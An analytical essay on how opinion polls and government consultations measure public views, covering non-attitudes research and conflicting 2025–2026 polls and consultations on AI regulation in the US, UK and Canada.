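Bourdieu thought that polls often push people into answering questions they have never considered. In 1964, the American political scientist Philip Converse had published evidence of how common this was. He used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side from one interview to the next, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Converse estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

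The pattern of answers didn't look like people changing their minds. If views had drifted gradually, someone's 1958 answer should have predicted their 1960 answer better than their 1956 answer did, but the two predicted it about equally well. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, the data almost perfectly fitted a model in which some people held a fixed view and everyone else answered at random. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had real views on that question. Researchers came to call the random answers non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no view until someone asked.

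In the two-group model, if 30% of people hold a fixed view and the other 70% flip a coin each time, half of that 70% will land on the same side twice by luck. Adding them to the 30% gives 65%, which is Converse's 13 in 20. The other questions fitted the model less well, so 30% is only an illustration, but it is sobering because Congress was actively debating these questions.

Unstable answers could also be the pollster's fault, if the questions were vague. Converse checked this by looking at people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview, and their answers to the same questions were much steadier. The wording evidently worked for people who had thought about the issue, though clearer wording might still help everyone else.

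George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati tested the problem more directly by asking people about a Public Affairs Act that didn't exist. About a third gave an opinion. When interviewers first offered people the chance to say they had no opinion, the share fell to about one in ten.

YouGov later repeated the experiment in Britain. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that 9% wanted to repeal the imaginary Act and 9% wanted to keep it. Men were twice as likely as women to have a view. The people who declined to answer this question were right to do so, which suggests that some of the gap Bourdieu found between men and women may have come from men's willingness to bluff. A separate British survey, about an invented Monetary Control Bill, found that people who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to offer an opinion, while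 people who knew more about it were less likely to.

These answers aren't purely random, because people look for clues about what the question means. YouGov told some respondents that Conservative politicians wanted to repeal the Act, and others that Labour politicians did. With no party named, 12% of Labour voters supported repeal and 11% opposed it. Those figures were 10% and 24% among Labour voters told that Conservatives wanted repeal, and 19% and 4% among those told that Labour did. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Conservative voters showed a similar pattern. In an American version, 39% of Republicans opposed repeal after hearing that Barack Obama supported it.

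### Do the errors cancel out?

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro offered the most important reply to Converse. National results are stable, though one might expect them to jump about if so many individuals answer at random. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) looked at 1,128 questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58% of them, opinion never moved by as much as 6 percentage points, roughly the smallest change that they could distinguish from sampling error. Of the 173 questions asked often enough to reveal rapid swings back and forth, only 31 showed any.

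Page and Shapiro's explanation is that careless answers are as likely to fall on one side as on the other, so in a large sample they cancel out, and what remains reflects the views of people who have them. They also found that opinion usually moved for understandable reasons. For example, support for a military response rose after reports of an attack on American forces, and support for spending on space fell in recessions.

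In a hypothetical poll of 100 people, 30 are informed and 70 are guessing. The informed people split 60–40 in favour of a policy, so 18 are for it and 12 against. Whether the poll shows the same majority depends on how the other 70 guess.

| | Informed | Guessing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses split evenly | 18 for, 12 against | 35 for, 35 against | 53 for, 47 against |
| Wording tilts guesses 40–60 | 18 for, 12 against | 28 for, 42 against | 46 for, 54 against |

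Page and Shapiro are right that the majority survives when the guesses split evenly, but it shrinks from 60% of the informed to 53% of everyone, which in a poll of 1,000 people is barely distinguishable from a tie. If the wording tilts the guesses far enough, the majority reverses even though no informed person has changed sides. A 40–60 tilt is more than enough, since the result reverses once fewer than 46% of the guessers choose "for."

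A lopsided majority is harder to overturn. If the informed people had split 90–10, the same tilt would still have left a 55–45 majority in favour. So the errors-cancel argument gives good support to a large majority that persists across differently worded questions, but very little to a narrow one that rests on a single wording.

The stability that Page and Shapiro found could come from question wording, because they compared questions that pollsters had repeated in identical words. A slanted question tilts respondents' guesses in the same direction each time, so the result is steady but wrong. Their stronger evidence is that answers to different questions fit together in ways that reflect recognisable values, which would be unlikely if the answers depended mainly on wording.

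YouGov's poll about an imaginary Act shows that guesses sometimes cancel out and sometimes don't. Guesses from the British public as a whole cancelled out almost perfectly, at 9% on each side, when the question didn't mention a party. But Labour voters' guesses no longer cancelled out once the question named one.

Misleading information can have the same effect as slanted wording. Page and Shapiro acknowledge that officials sometimes deceive the public, especially about foreign affairs, where the press depends on them for news. They also draw on Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that if people judge a claim independently and each has a better than even chance of being right, a large majority is much more likely to be right than any one of its members. But when everyone hears the same false report, their errors are no longer independent, and each person may be more likely to be wrong than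 right, so a larger majority is no more reliable.

Verba answered by choosing subjects on which people don't have to guess. Their opinions on a complicated bill may be flimsy, but they know better than any expert whether they had trouble paying for food last year. He also thought their basic values were fairly stable. This reply defends a good deal of polling, but not the many questions about whether people favour a particular law.

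### Correcting false beliefs about other people

Polls may also change the opinions they measure. By 1940 critics were complaining of a bandwagon effect, in which people who read that most of the country favours something come to favour it themselves. Allport, who had helped to establish that people conform in this way, took the complaint seriously. But he replied in *Polls and the Science of Public Opinion* that politicians and lobbyists had always claimed the public was on their side, and that polls at least made it possible to base such claims on fact.

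He thought ignorance of other people's opinions, which he called pluralistic ignorance, was the greater danger. People who don't know what others think tend to assume that others agree with them. If propaganda has persuaded them of something, they suppose it has persuaded everyone else, and this supposed agreement strengthens their belief. An accurate poll breaks the cycle by showing people what others think.

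This defence holds even if the public is neither wise nor well informed, because a poll still lets people check a claim that "everyone" or "nobody" wants AI development to stop. But the poll has to be accurate, as Allport stressed. If a newspaper published the 46–54 result from the example above, its readers would come away with a false belief about the majority and a number that seemed to support it.

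Allport was also an early critic of the questions pollsters asked. He counted 198 questions that Gallup's institute asked between 1937 and 1940, and found that those about abstractions such as national policy outnumbered those about people's own lives by three to one. He argued that few people could judge a plan to reorganise the Supreme Court, but everyone could say how they were doing, what they wanted for themselves and what they would give up to get it.

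### What better technique can fix

Pollsters can reduce the problem of non-attitudes by offering a "no opinion" option, which removes many of the guesses, as the Cincinnati experiments showed. Publishing the share of people who choose it prevents the distortion that Bourdieu described. To check for wording effects, pollsters can give two versions of a question to random halves of the sample and report both results. If the majority gives the same answer to both, the result probably doesn't depend on the wording.

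Pollsters face a trade-off, however, in how they treat people without a view. If they encourage these people to drop out, the remaining answers over-represent the educated, which undermines Verba's equal representation. Pressing everyone to answer produces more guesses, which the question's wording can sway. Reporting the results both ways makes the problem visible but doesn't settle which figure is the public's opinion. Fishkin's deliberative polls avoid the choice, but they measure the opinion of a better-informed public than the real one.

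The missing intensity Blumer complained about is also partly a technical problem. Allport had suggested in 1940 that pollsters measure how strongly people felt about an issue and what they would do about it, and he knew of no American firm that asked the second question. Verba's survey later did something similar by recording what people had done.

Polling technique can't settle what counts as a neutral question. Most pollsters would say that naming a party in the question about the Public Affairs Act biased the answers. Bourdieu would have said that it made the question more realistic, because people normally form opinions by seeing which groups are on which side. Technique also can't get a question asked if no sponsor wants to pay for it.

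A poll can't establish how much weight each opinion should get. Counting everyone equally is a choice about how democracy should work, and a larger sample or better wording won't justify it. Even if the Who Decides survey were perfectly worded, a legislator would still have to choose between voters' broad but mild wish for a say over AI and the demands of a small group that cares about little else.

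## How polls about AI reach different answers

In November 2025, one poll seemed to show that American voters strongly supported federal preemption, which would block states from making their own rules on AI, while another seemed to show that they strongly opposed it. The Senate had rejected preemption 99–1 that summer, but Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was interested in adding it to the annual military bill.

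TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, had Morning Consult survey 1,978 registered voters for its *National Tracking Poll* (2025). The first finding is that 75% want a single national policy on AI development. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, had YouGov ask voters about blocking state rules for its *Poll*, and 57% opposed it, 19% supported it and 24% were unsure. Among those who took a side, 75% were against, so each sponsor could claim the support of three-quarters of voters.

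### What each preemption poll offered

TechNet asked people to choose between "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies." The national option won by 71% to 29%. Respondents had to pick one "even if neither is exactly right," and couldn't answer "don't know." When the group's other questions about AI rules allowed that answer, 14% to 22% gave it. So the 71% probably includes many people who had no view.

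Each respondent then answered twelve more questions, nearly all of which suggested reasons to want a national standard. In one, Morning Consult noted that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year and asked how concerned people were that this "fragmented system" would make it harder to beat China. Others linked national rules to start-ups, jobs and security. Only one sentence made a case for state rules, that some people think federal regulation is too slow. Morning Consult then repeated the original question, adding the words "after learning more," and support for the national option rose from 71% to 75%. TechNet's summary gives only the later figure.

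The extra questions shifted the result by only 4 points, or about 80 people. But the first answer wasn't a neutral baseline, because Morning Consult had just asked about China winning the AI race, other countries moving faster than the United States, and whether a national standard would keep American companies competitive.

The summary also changed the meaning of one question. In the survey, 68% agreed that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to identify security vulnerabilities and "should not set national security standards" for AI. That is easy to agree with, because most people think of national security as a federal job. The summary drops the word "national," so voters appear to have said that states shouldn't set any security standards for AI.

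The Institute for Family Studies did let people say they were unsure, but its question combined two issues. It asked for views on Congress using a military spending bill to pass a provision "that would block states from regulating artificial intelligence." A voter who dislikes unrelated additions to military bills could oppose this without objecting to a block on state regulation. The institute also didn't mention any federal rules that might replace the state ones. It overstated its result by claiming majorities "across parties," when only 43% of Trump voters opposed the provision, while 25% supported it and 32% were unsure.

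A third poll from the same week helps separate these issues. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, surveyed 2,257 likely voters online. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), 52% said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws and 35% said they shouldn't. That question described a bill in Congress but didn't mention the military bill. Later the group offered a compromise that the other two sponsors hadn't, a federal minimum that states could add to. Given a choice between that and a single national standard, 53% chose the minimum and 34% chose the single standard.

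This poll had its own problems. Only 1,529 people answered the question about the compromise, and by then they had read several questions describing preemption as a Republican policy. Republicans favoured letting states make AI laws by 47% to 41% on an earlier question, but preferred a single national standard by 46% to 38% on the later one. The two questions offered different options, so the party label may not explain the shift, but party labels had a similar effect in YouGov's experiment with the imaginary Public Affairs Act.

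The most neutral question came a few months later, when the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a probability sample whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% weren't sure.

| Sponsor | Choice offered | Result |
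|---|---|---|
| TechNet | One national policy, or 50 state policies | 71% national, 29% state |
| Institute for Family Studies | Blocking state AI rules through a military spending bill | 57% oppose, 19% support, 24% unsure |
| Demand Progress | Whether states should be allowed to make AI laws | 52% yes, 35% no, 12% unsure |
| Demand Progress | A federal minimum plus state rules, or a national standard only | 53% minimum, 34% national only, 13% unsure |
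| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Who should take the lead | 52% federal, 15% states, 33% unsure |

These answers are compatible. Most people with a view want the federal government to lead, and most also don't want Congress to stop the states from acting. A federal minimum that states can add to would satisfy both. Even in TechNet's survey, 70% agreed that national standards would be crucial and could "still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents."

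TechNet's 75% is therefore fair evidence that voters dislike the idea of fifty separate sets of rules, but poor evidence that they want preemption. Likewise, the institute's 57% is no evidence that voters oppose federal rules. Many voters also have no firm opinion about who should regulate AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that a December 2025 Fox News poll found little agreement on the question.

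### How sponsors influence the answers

A sponsor can affect a result by choosing what respondents think about first. TechNet and Demand Progress each reminded people of an opponent before asking them about the policy. TechNet brought up China, while Demand Progress asked whether respondents trusted technology companies to prioritise safety (70% did not) and whether those companies had too much influence over AI policy (78% thought they did).

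An example inside the question can also influence the answer. In September 2025, Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways, "for instance by" developing biological or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users, and 63% said yes. It is hard to answer no when a question asks only what *could* happen and supplies the evidence. It then asked whether AI companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them.

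Sponsors also decide which polls to publish, as Nixon's White House did. During Alex Bores's 2026 campaign for Congress, groups spending for and against him each gave journalists a poll of the race. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* describes the results as starkly different, and each group claimed its advertising was working.

Some sponsors are open about their aims. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), a survey of 3,969 likely voters in eight states, describes the institute's purpose as educating people about the "urgent need for public oversight of AI." Readers can take that aim into account, but they can't tell from it how much to adjust the figures.

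A sponsor can also try to be neutral. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies and found that 62% of voters nationally agreed that states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home. They acknowledged that the institute had campaigned against preemption and said they had worded every question as neutrally as possible. As evidence, they noted that several respondents had complained of a bias *towards* AI companies. This is weak evidence, because people who detest AI could find a balanced survey too friendly to it. Comparing two wordings would have been a better test.

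Outsiders can often learn more from results the sponsor would not have wanted. TechNet had no obvious reason to want 70% of respondents to agree that national standards could leave room for state action, and Demand Progress had no obvious reason to want Republicans to prefer a single national standard. But a poll can only produce such results on the questions it includes. As Bourdieu argued, sponsors choose the questions before anyone answers them, and TechNet did not ask whether AI companies should face stricter rules.

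### What people think "AI" means

Polls from organizations with no obvious stake in the answer can also appear to disagree. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two from 2025. Ipsos asked whether the benefits of products and services that use AI outweigh the drawbacks, and Americans split almost evenly, 42% saying yes and 41% no. The Pew Research Center asked how people felt about AI and found that 50% were concerned and only 10% excited.

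These results are compatible, since someone can worry about a technology and still think it does more good than harm. Ipsos's surveys contain both views. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that 63% of Americans told Ipsos that products and services using AI made them nervous. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found in a single survey that 57% of people thought AI was moving too fast, but that 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% were pessimistic.

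In Pew's survey, 40% of people were neither mainly concerned nor mainly excited. When YouGov (2026) let respondents choose as many feelings as they liked, 54% chose "cautious," 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical." Concern was about as common as in Pew's survey, but many people evidently had other feelings that a choice between concern and excitement would have missed.

Second Raven suggested that the polls also disagreed because people had different things in mind when they heard "AI." In October 2025 it put the Ipsos question to 500 American adults, matched to the census, and had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Most pictured tools such as ChatGPT. Others thought of search engines, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.

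The biggest difference was between people who had thought only about AI's effects on individuals and the 36% who had also considered its effects on society, including jobs, privacy and who benefits. In the first group, 62% said AI had more benefits than drawbacks and 10% disagreed. In the second, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Second Raven concluded that the two groups gave nearly opposite answers to the same question.

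The gap in agreement between the groups, 62% against 31%, is far too large to be chance. It is less certain that the second group leaned against AI. That group had about 180 people, and the difference between its two answers was 8 points, which is within the margin of error of about 12 points for a random sample of that size. Opinion may therefore have been evenly split.

The cause of the gap is also unclear. Second Raven says that what people were thinking about "determined entirely" how they answered, and predicts that opinion will turn against AI as more people consider society. But the interviewer asked for people's reasons after they had answered. Someone who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses to explain an opinion formed for other reasons. A pollster could test the claim by asking a random half of the sample to think about their own lives and the other half to think about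 society.

The study doesn't fully explain the contrast between Pew and Ipsos either. Second Raven didn't repeat Pew's question, and when it asked the Ipsos question, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. The firm calls this result familiar, but Ipsos had found twice as much disagreement.

A later poll suggests that thinking about their own lives doesn't reliably make people favourable to AI. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That was up 11 points from April 2025, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). People may have counted the risk of losing their job as part of daily life, which would make the distinction that Second Raven drew less clear. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that people were divided about AI's effect on health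 care.

Second Raven has a stake in its conclusion because it recommends its own method, AI-assisted interviews, as a remedy for confusing polls. But pollsters can deal with much of the problem by asking narrower questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely effect over ten years in 13 areas. For medical research, 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one, while for personal privacy and data security the figures were 6% and 69%. To answer a question about "AI" in general, people have to average over such areas, and each person can weight them differently.

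### Agreement and priority

Respondents can sincerely support a policy without caring much whether it happens. In the September poll for Who Decides, for example, voters agreed that the public should decide AI's future but ranked AI last of 13 issues. Their agreement probably came easily because the alternative, as Gold describes it, was billionaires in Silicon Valley, and few voters of either party would choose them.

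Other polls before the midterm elections also found that voters cared more about other issues than about AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war came first in Gallup's survey. In an AP-NORC survey, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

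AP-NORC's separate poll on AI does not necessarily show the reverse, even though about 8 in 10 adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. People who rate goals one at a time can call all of them important, but people who rank them have to put something last.

Ratings are more useful for comparing goals within AI policy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the same poll, about half of adults gave high importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. TechNet had found that 69% were concerned about China winning the AI race, but that included the 36% who were only "somewhat" concerned, so the two polls' results differ less than they appear to.

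A low ranking for AI can understate how much people care about it, because some of their worries about AI fall under other headings. A voter who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill would probably choose the cost of living from a list of issues. EconoTimes also cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. When Toscano and Stone asked parents what worried them about their children's future, 38% chose AI's effect on job prospects, well below health (51%) but above climate change (21%).

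How much voters prioritize an issue matters most when a sponsor claims that they will punish a politician over it. When Demand Progress asked how people would react if their member of Congress supported a bill blocking state AI laws, 46% said they would be less likely to vote for that member and 30% said more likely. The question covers one issue, while voters in an election weigh many, so the real effect is likely to be much smaller. The 24% who said "much less likely" are probably a better guide to its upper limit, though people are not very good at predicting their own votes.

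### What stays the same across polls

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, whatever they think of particular policies. They said so in the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Blue Rose's survey, an Economist poll published by YouGov (2026) and the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes.

| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
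|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Blue Rose Research, March | 57% | 26% | 2% |
| YouGov, May–June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, September (Ortutay and Sanders) | 64% | 27% | 8% |

In Pew's poll, 16% weren't sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone in its poll gave a view. The share saying "too fast" was almost the same in both. The other two answers were more common in AP-NORC's poll, which suggests that people who would otherwise be unsure tend to choose those when they have to give an answer. The polls were seven months apart, so opinion may also have changed a little.

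The share of people who say AI is moving too fast varies between polls. It was only about half of voters in the Who Decides poll, and it ranged from 55% to 77% in the polls that Hendrix compared. The difference between the parties is even less certain. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. YouGov found a gap of 5 points, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. Both polls found a majority in each party, but people could present the pace of AI as a partisan issue or a unifying one by choosing which poll to cite.

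Support for more regulation is also steady. In June and July 2026, 68% of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, close to the 65% who said so earlier in the year. In both polls, 8% said it had done too much. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that most voters wanted new rules, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

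Support for regulating AI isn't just support for regulation in general. Demand Progress found that 61% of Republicans worried more that the government would regulate business as a whole too much, while 62% worried more that it wouldn't regulate AI enough. The group had a reason to want that result, but it worded both questions similarly, so slanted wording is unlikely to explain the difference.

National figures could stay steady even if many people were answering at random, as Converse's work on non-attitudes showed. Annenberg can test for this because it interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys. Their answers about AI's expected effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two surveys, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers and 0 would mean no relation. If 30% of people had fixed views on an evenly split yes-or-no question and the rest answered by coin flip, as in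 Converse's model, the correlation would be about 0.3.

Answers about how often people used AI had a correlation of 0.66 across the two surveys, so their expectations were almost as stable as their reports of their own behaviour. This is encouraging, but the calculation covers 1,089 people and apparently leaves out those who were unsure, who are the most likely to have no real view. Annenberg also used the same wording both times, so any effect of the wording would have been stable as well.

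In the same panel, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, and it rose just as much among those interviewed twice. The survey could therefore detect shifts in opinion, so it is unlikely to have missed one on regulation, where the figure held steady.

A politician can reasonably cite these polls to claim that most Americans want more caution and more rules. The polls don't show that voters support any particular bill, because people who agree that the government has done too little may want different things. They also don't show whom voters trust to write the rules. Rasmussen found that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI, but AP-NORC found almost no difference between the parties, at 23% for Democrats and 21% for Republicans, with 39% saying neither could be trusted to do a good job.

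### The case against AI surveys

*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 academic papers to examine how researchers conduct surveys about AI. Of these, 15 didn't disclose who had funded the work, 10 didn't say where they had found participants, and 38 didn't report testing their materials beforehand. Fourteen claimed to have representative samples. The paper argues that researchers use the word "representative" so loosely that it creates an "illusion of representation."

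Pollsters might have caught some of the problems with the word "AI" by first asking a few people what they thought the questions meant. Tahaei and colleagues did this for their trial survey of 282 people in six countries and learned, for example, that a Japanese reader might take a request for a "story" about AI to mean either a factual event or a rumour. They admit they still made the mistake of running the survey only in English, even in countries where many people speak another language, and some participants replied in other languages.

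In one of their examples, Google publicised the optimism about AI in its large survey with Ipsos, while other Ipsos surveys showed that people were becoming more nervous. Both findings could be accurate, as the American results show, but a reader who saw only Google's would be misled.

Tahaei and colleagues left out organisations such as Pew and Gallup, so their figures describe academic papers, not the polls politicians usually quote. Missing information prevents readers from checking a survey's results, but it doesn't prove the results are wrong.

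Tahaei and colleagues object more broadly that respondents have no control over a survey. Respondents don't choose its topics, and they rarely see the results or get to correct the researchers' interpretation. Tahaei and colleagues want researchers to design surveys with the communities they study, which would probably produce better questions, particularly about harms that a sponsor hadn't considered. But someone would still have to decide who speaks for each community, and a sponsor could still publish a misleading summary.

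Publishing the full questionnaire is a more modest protection, and it takes almost no effort. TechNet published its questionnaire, so readers can see that voters agreed to "national security standards," which TechNet shortened to "security standards" in its summary.

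## Consultations: asking anyone who wishes to reply

A pollster decides whom to ask and usually limits them to a few fixed answers. When a government runs a consultation, anyone may reply, at any length, and may object that the government has asked the wrong question.

The government publishes a draft or a set of questions and sets a deadline for replies. Submissions range from one-line emails to long legal briefs. Officials sort these by topic and summarise them, and the government publishes a response that sets out what it has decided and why. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) followed these steps on a small scale. Its working group released a draft in March 2025 with a feedback form and received more than 60 submissions. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. The final version summarised the feedback and explained how the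 group had used it.

### What officials must do with the replies

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies turn laws into detailed rules. An agency must publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before making the rule final. Courts have also interpreted the Act as requiring agencies to respond to significant comments, as Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOCKET*, a study of 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies. A comment's significance depends on its content, so an agency can answer a million identical letters with one paragraph but can't safely ignore a single letter that exposes a flaw in its reasoning.

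This duty applies to binding rules. An agency that only wants ideas can issue a request for information, and it doesn't have to answer the replies.

Britain has no general statute of this kind. Its courts apply the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case about school closures. A public body that consults must do so while its plans can still change, give people enough information and time to respond, and conscientiously consider their replies. Parliament can add specific duties. For the consultation on copyright and AI, it required the government to publish a report and an economic assessment covering every option by 18 March 2026. Neither country's law obliges officials to do what most respondents want.

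### Why the count means little

The White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) presented the "huge volume" of replies as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI. Many replies show that some people care, but not how many people hold a view, because respondents select themselves. Self-selection also misled the *Literary Digest* in its 1936 presidential poll, when Landon's supporters were more eager than Roosevelt's to return their ballots.

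Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared AI consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which drew 510, 326 and 73 replies. The problem is who replied. In Colombia, 42 of the 73 replies came from academia and only 3 from civil society organisations. Aaronson and Moreno complain that less than 1% of each population took part, but that isn't a problem in itself, since a good national poll also reaches far less than 1%.

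Organised interests have staff who watch for consultations and respond to them. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests about AI. They set aside 10,452 as too short to contain much substance, and individuals had written about 80% of those. Businesses wrote 709 of the 2,664 comments left after further exclusions, more than any other group. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines also favour people with time and resources.

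Campaigns can multiply replies by giving supporters a template. The people who send one may be sincere, but how many do so depends partly on the campaign's mailing list and budget. The copies also repeat the same argument, which may be why earlier research cited by Tran and colleagues found that mass comments had little measurable influence on final rules.

### The fake comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down particular websites. Spangher and colleagues put the number of comments on the proposal at 25 million, more than half of all the comments they collected from 44 agencies over ten years.

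New York's attorney general reported in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments her office counted were fake. The country's largest broadband companies funded a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments. The campaign's marketing firms were supposed to recruit real supporters, but most used people's names without their consent. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names.

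The FCC repealed the rules that December. The fraud had made its count of comments worthless as a measure of opinion for or against the rules, but did less harm to the arguments people had submitted. Unusually, the commission cited individual comments in its response, and a researcher, Cassandra Handan-Nader, later used those citations to recover about 1,200 links between comments and replies.

Officials and researchers can group identical comments automatically, so copies waste less of their time. A language model could word each fake comment differently, which would make the fakes much harder to group. False evidence is a worse problem than inflated counts, because an agency that sensibly ignores the number of comments still has to consider a made-up account of how a rule affected someone.

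### What consultations bring out

Replies are much more useful for their content than as a measure of what the public wants. Spangher and colleagues found that about 30% of comments had technical content, such as citations of statutes or discussion of specific provisions. The main concerns also differed by group. About 67% of law firms' comments were mainly about legal questions and 63% of industry comments were mainly about economic costs, while labour unions' most common concern was safety, at 39%. A poll of 1,000 adults would reach very few of the workers or firms that a particular rule covers, and its questions wouldn't cover whether the agency had the legal power to make the rule.

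Agencies use wording from some of these comments in their rules. Of the comments that Spangher and colleagues matched to modified provisions, 11% contained wording that the agency took up, compared with 26% for newly added provisions. These figures are probably overestimates, because a language model made the judgments and human reviewers confirmed only 80% of the ones they checked. They also leave out comments on provisions that the agency didn't change.

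A published response is weaker evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court.

Tran and colleagues found little sign in public comments that companies are overwhelming AI regulators with technical information nobody else can match, as some people fear. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. This is only partly reassuring, because a company's own test data can be valuable without any citations, and companies can also lobby officials in private.

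### Britain: copyright and AI

The British government consulted for ten weeks from December 2024 on how AI developers could use copyrighted works to train their models. It offered four options and said it preferred a copyright exception that creators could opt out of. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) reports a little over 11,500 replies, including more than 3,000 based on templates. The government had promised that a person would read every reply without using AI. About 80 officials did so, recording the themes and sentiment of the answers to each question.

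Of the 10,112 replies to the online survey, 88% supported requiring licences in all cases, 7% wanted no change and 3% supported the government's preferred option. Template replies can't explain this gap, because even if 3,000 of them had come through the survey and all supported licences, removing them would still leave support at about 83%. Creators had a strong reason to reply, and the government acknowledged that the result partly reflected how many of them did. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured one of the two exceptions.

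The 88% figure doesn't show that some respondents in AI and research also disliked the opt-out plan. They thought it was more restrictive than the rules in other countries. The government had designed the plan as a compromise, but it was losing support on both sides.

In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK government no longer preferred the opt-out exception. It gave the "strong views from the consultation" as one reason, along with gaps in the evidence and rapid changes in AI and in other countries. But it didn't adopt the licensing requirement that 88% had supported, and it postponed any reform until it had more evidence. Copyright and AI had also become a major topic in Parliament while the consultation was open, so the replies were probably not the only pressure on the government.

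### The United States: the AI Action Plan

In early 2025, the White House asked the public what it should include in its AI Action Plan. NITRD, a federal programme that coordinates research on information technology, published 10,068 replies. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 755 from organisations and more than 9,000 from individuals in its analysis *AI in every home*. It isn't clear how officials sorted or weighed the replies, but since NITRD had published them, IAPP could compare the organisations' requests with the plan that came out in July.

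The plan included several of the organisations' common requests, such as AI education, more energy for data centres and cooperation between government and industry. It left out three others: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. Nearly all the individuals had raised copyright. The plan also gave a high priority to opposing "woke AI," which few organisations had mentioned.

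The comments may not have influenced the plan, even where the two matched. The presidential order that began the process had already set the goal of American dominance in AI, and building more data centres would have served that goal whatever people wrote.

### Canada: language models sort the replies

Canada's consultation on its AI strategy ran for 30 days in October 2025. The official summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), from the federal innovation and economy department (ISED), reports more than 11,300 respondents, 83% of them individuals. About 3,100 gave their age, and only 5% of those were 65 or older, compared with nearly a fifth of Canada's population.

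Many of the questions presupposed that Canada should expand its AI industry, including one about what support would make Canadian AI companies "own the podium." More than 150 people and organisations signed an open letter asking for more time and a rewritten survey, according to *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, published by the technology news site BetaKit. Some signatories then organised a rival, the People's Consultation on AI.

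The department had 64,600 answers to 26 questions. It used language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort them into themes, and staff checked the results at several stages. It also took some of the summary's wording directly from the models' output. The summary appeared about three months after the deadline, while Britain's first figures took almost ten months.

ISED required a success rate of at least 90% in sorting the answers, which would still allow about 6,500 errors. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted that the department hadn't disclosed its prompts or explained how it measured success. Random errors would hardly affect the main themes, but if the models tended to put unusual objections into familiar categories, those objections could disappear, and an overall success rate wouldn't show it.

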